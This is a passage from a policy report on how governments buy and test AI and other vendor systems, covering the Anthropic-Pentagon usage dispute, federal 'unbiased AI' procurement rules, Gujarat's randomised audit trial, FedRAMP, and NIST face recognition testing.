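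That is a good reason for Congress to decide. If existing law doesn't address what AI can do with bought data, as Anthropic argues, a statute could fix this for every vendor and later administration. Legislators would debate it in public, and courts could enforce it. A usage policy binds only one company's customers, and the company can drop it in the next negotiation. But Congress may take years to act, or may permit more than Anthropic would. Contracts will set some of the limits in the meantime, so it still matters whether companies can negotiate them without fear of being blacklisted.

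### When the government specifies how a model behaves

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over what people may do with a model. The White House has also told agencies how the models they buy should answer questions. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model must be "truth-seeking", which includes answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. It must also show "ideological neutrality" and not favour what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

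The White House budget office turned these principles into procurement guidance that December. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), presents the aim as reliable outputs without harmful ideological bias. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the memorandum to its own purchases and had told staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy these models.

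Here the buyer has written the part of the specification that states its values, but the order contains no measure or threshold for either principle. An agency could ask a model 200 pairs of questions that differ only in which political party they mention, and count the pairs that get unequal treatment. Someone would still have to decide whether the questions were fair and how many unequal pairs were too many. If the agency leaves those decisions to the vendor, the vendor will again be choosing its own test.

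The order makes this fairly likely. It directed the budget office to let vendors show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as evaluations, specifications or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), and to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A system prompt is good evidence of a deliberate instruction to favour one side, but it doesn't reliably show how the model behaves, since a slant can also come from the training data. A vendor's own evaluations have the same weakness as the "internal testing" on city FactSheets.

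These documents have more force than a FactSheet. Under the order, contracts must require compliance with the principles, and a vendor that loses its contract for failing to comply must pay for the model's removal. Crowell & Moring's *White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advised vendors to review the new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination or legal liability. That risk gives vendors a reason to avoid false statements. But to find out whether a model is neutral, an agency still needs questions that the vendor did not write. The General Services Administration, which repeatedly tests chatbots on USAi, would be well placed to ask them.

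### The buyer and the public it buys for

A private company can largely decide for itself what it wants from a product, but the Pentagon and other agencies buy on behalf of people who may disagree with them and with one another. If an administration writes its own idea of neutrality into a contract, supporters of the other party may consider the resulting model biased, and the next administration may rewrite the clause.

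The conflict is sharper with surveillance, because the Pentagon might watch the same people it protects. Citizens have an interest in both an effective military and their own privacy. The Pentagon is responsible mainly for military effectiveness, so it may give privacy less weight than citizens would. Something similar happened with Horizon, where the acceptance terms reflected the Post Office's needs and not those of its sub-postmasters.

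Anthropic's limits may have been closer to what the public wanted, but the litigation can't establish that. The groups that filed briefs on Anthropic's side included civil liberties organisations, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They represent a wide range of informed opinion, but not necessarily a majority of citizens. A strict vendor also doesn't necessarily share the public's priorities. Another company might refuse to let its model support a defensive operation that most people favour.

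Citizens can judge these limits only if they can read them. Much of what the public knows about the limits on military AI comes from a lawsuit and an OpenAI statement that quotes part of its contract. The Pentagon could publish the use restrictions in each of its AI agreements while keeping operations secret. Voters and Congress would then at least know which uses the contracts prohibit and which they leave to the Pentagon's own policies.

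## What happens when the vendor does not control the test

A buyer that distrusts a vendor's figures can ask an outsider to do the testing. Whether this helps depends on who chooses and pays the outsider and who decides what the test measures. The best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The US government's long-running evaluation of face recognition is the best example of a test that vendors do not control.

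### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

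Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. An audit firm that reported a violation also risked losing the plant's business.

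The economists worked with the regulator on a randomised trial of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
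- In the second year, they paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Late in the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particulates in chimney gas, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The colleges' readings placed 19% of plants in that range.

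### What the new system changed

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

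About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That slightly overstates the result, because the paper found a clear reduction only in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

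The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that its benefits were $7,300. They introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

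Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015 and used software to make the assignments, so that officials could not choose who audited whom. India's national audit rules of 2025 do not go as far. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they mention possible random allocation, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that they do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

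### What carries over to AI

The main result is that the same firm reports differently depending on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone checks its work. Anyone who hires outsiders to test AI can use this finding. Gujarat's auditors already had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, but these requirements had not kept them honest.

A buyer can also copy the surprise checks easily, and needs few of them. If a tester invents ten results and the buyer re-checks each with a probability of 20%, the chance of checking at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Re-running part of a software test is usually cheaper than sending engineers up a chimney, as long as the buyer can still get the version the tester used.

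In Gujarat, however, the regulator had already set the measures and the limits. Auditors and colleges took the same readings with the same equipment, so a large gap between their results usually meant the auditor was wrong. Paying testers differently makes them report the agreed measure truthfully, but it doesn't improve the measure. An honest auditor of ShotSpotter, using the formula in New York's contract, would have confirmed the vendor's inflated score. Two honest testers of Epic's sepsis alert could get very different results if one used billing codes to define sepsis.

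The plants also had a reason to respond, because a bad reading could shut them down. If an AI vendor's contract sets no consequence for a poor result, the vendor can read an accurate report and change nothing.

Random assignment may suit AI less well. A new auditor can measure smoke on the first day, but a new AI tester may need weeks to understand a complicated system and its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. An agency could assign a tester for several years, as long as the vendor had no say in the choice.

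### Cloud companies that pay their assessors

In FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, a company that wants federal customers normally hires an accredited assessor to check its service against the government's security requirements. As in Gujarat, the government sets the standard and the company being assessed pays the assessor.

That arrangement is a reason to suspect the assessments but does not prove them wrong. Assessors could lose their accreditation, and agencies can read the reports before accepting a service. To measure the problem, the government could have a second assessor repeat a random sample of checks, as the colleges did.

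In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, began an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks that can run continuously. Automation leaves an assessor less room to be lenient, and it can catch a setting that a company changes after the assessment. It offers less protection if the company's own systems supply the data and nobody verifies it. The GSA's main goal was faster approval, so the overhaul does not test whether assessors report differently when someone other than the company pays them.

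### NIST's sealed tests of face recognition

Vendors have much less influence over the face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. According to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, any company in the world can submit an algorithm for free. NIST runs it on photographs that the company never sees and publishes the results. M-25-22 also requires that vendors not see the test data when agencies run independent tests.

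The algorithm converts each of two photographs into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches the alert threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. The system can make a false match, which links two different people, or a miss, which fails to link two photographs of the same person.

NIST has put hundreds of algorithms through its public tests without needing to see how the software works. Some vendors told US cities that performance figures are proprietary, but NIST's tests make that excuse hard to accept.

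Measuring every algorithm the same way matters as much as keeping the test data sealed. In its main comparison of pairs of photographs, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same rate of false matches, often one in a million, and then compares their miss rates. A vendor therefore can't look better by quoting a low miss rate at a threshold that produces many false matches.

Even average products now miss few people when the photographs are good. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on a field of more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th in a test on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

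The products differ far more in whom they wrongly match. One of Grother's charts covers 38 algorithms searching a database for people who are not in it. NIST set each threshold so that about one in 500 searches for an Eastern European woman produced a false match. At the same setting, searches for East Asian women wrongly returned another East Asian woman at these rates:

| Algorithm | Searches for East Asian women that produced a false match |
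|---|---|
| Best of the 38 | About 1 in 1,600 |
| Median | About 1 in 13 |
| Worst | About 2 in 5 |

A buyer that looked only at the results for Eastern European women would think that all 38 were equally good.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* publishes each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes, along with the ratio between them. It also explains why buyers have to deal with missed matches and false matches differently. Missed matches depend heavily on the picture, so a buyer can reduce them with better lighting or a camera that adjusts to a person's height. False matches occur even between excellent portraits, partly because some groups are scarce in the vendor's training data. Consistent with this, some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. A better camera cannot make up for gaps in the training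 data, so the buyer may need a different product.

### Why a good score does not settle the threshold

Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets "to implement a policy". His example is a casino that compares every visitor with a list of 500 known cheats. Let F be the false match rate for one comparison and N the number of people on the list. The probability that an innocent visitor matches somebody on it is

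1 − (1 − F)ᴺ,

which is close to N × F when that product is small. With F at one in a million, each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino gets about five false alarms.

Five false alarms a day may be acceptable if a guard only takes a second look, but not if the guard throws people out. With 5,000 names on the list, the same threshold would produce about 50 a day. The casino could raise the threshold to reduce them, but it would then miss more cheats.

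Under the same formula, with a national database of 12 million photographs and a false match rate of one in a million, almost every search for someone who is not in the database would produce a false match. Some algorithms avoid this by keeping the share of searches that produce a false match roughly constant as the database grows, so a buyer has to look at results for searches like its own.

A single threshold also produces different error rates for different groups. In Grother's figures for one 2023 algorithm, the false match rate was about one in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 between Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times as high. NIST can measure this gap, but the buyer has to choose between raising the threshold for everyone, which means accepting more misses, and using another algorithm.

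Police investigators often set no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of faces, such as the eight most similar, and a person reviews them. If the suspect is not in the database, every face is wrong and the reviewer has to reject them all. People find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or short of time. A ranking of algorithms does not measure how well a particular police force makes these comparisons.

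### Testing AI for federal agencies

NIST is now helping GSA test a much wider range of AI. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed an agreement to support USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the partners will develop guidelines for assessing AI before agencies use it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA said CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The agencies also plan checklists for other agencies to use.

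The plan to test models in real work is promising. In face recognition, NIST can usually establish whether two photographs show the same person. But a model that summarises benefit claims could leave out a detail that is trivial in one office and decides the case in another, so the staff who handle the claims need to help decide what counts as an error. Shared guidelines would be most useful to agencies with few technical experts, like the Department of Veterans Affairs.

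The announcements describe plans but give no results, minimum scores or commitment to publish how each model performs. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The available figures cover only use of the platform, so they show that agencies want somewhere to try models, but not that the tests have led them to choose better ones. GSA also plans to charge for the platform, which was free at first, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. A fee could discourage the small agencies that most need help with testing.

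The testers are independent of the vendors but have their own goal, which GSA says is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". GSA can pursue that goal and still test honestly, but finding that a model is not worth using would slow adoption. Publishing the results would let outsiders check whether GSA reports the bad ones too.

### Where independent tests fall short

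Cost limits how many products anyone can test properly. One large NIST face recognition test can serve every buyer who reads the results, but a city that wants to know how a system performs on its own streets has to pay for a trial like the one Chicago has planned for gunshot detection. Testing can also be interrupted when it relies on one public laboratory. In 2025 NIST put its face and iris tests on hold to upgrade its systems, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, and no vendor could get a new score from it in the meantime.

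Sealed data stop a vendor from training on the answers, but the vendor still knows what the test measures and can concentrate on that. It may also be able to submit several versions and advertise the best score, which is most misleading when the test is small. Suppose a vendor has five chatbots that each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on a fresh set of 100 questions. Luck will move a typical score by about four points, and the best of the five will average nearly 85%. With 10,000 questions per test, the best would average only about half a point above 80%. A buyer with a small test should therefore allow only one attempt or ask to see every score.

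Secrecy protects the test but also makes its mistakes harder to find. Grother notes that some apparent false matches in a large set of police photographs are labelling errors, in which the algorithm correctly matched photographs of one person listed under two identities. Vendors and buyers can't look for such errors in photographs they are not allowed to see. Buyers also can't check how closely the photographs resemble those from their own cameras. A tester could release a small sample for inspection and keep the rest sealed.

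Even a perfect test of the algorithm would miss much of what can go wrong when people use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, even though video showed the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but an officer would also have prevented it by comparing her with the video.

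The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers the system had wrongly flagged. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after one bad match. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false alarms were more common in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid could have learned this by recording what happened after each alert and comparing its stores. NIST could not have learned it for them, because the results depended on Rite Aid's cameras, its list of suspects and what its staff did when the system flagged someone.
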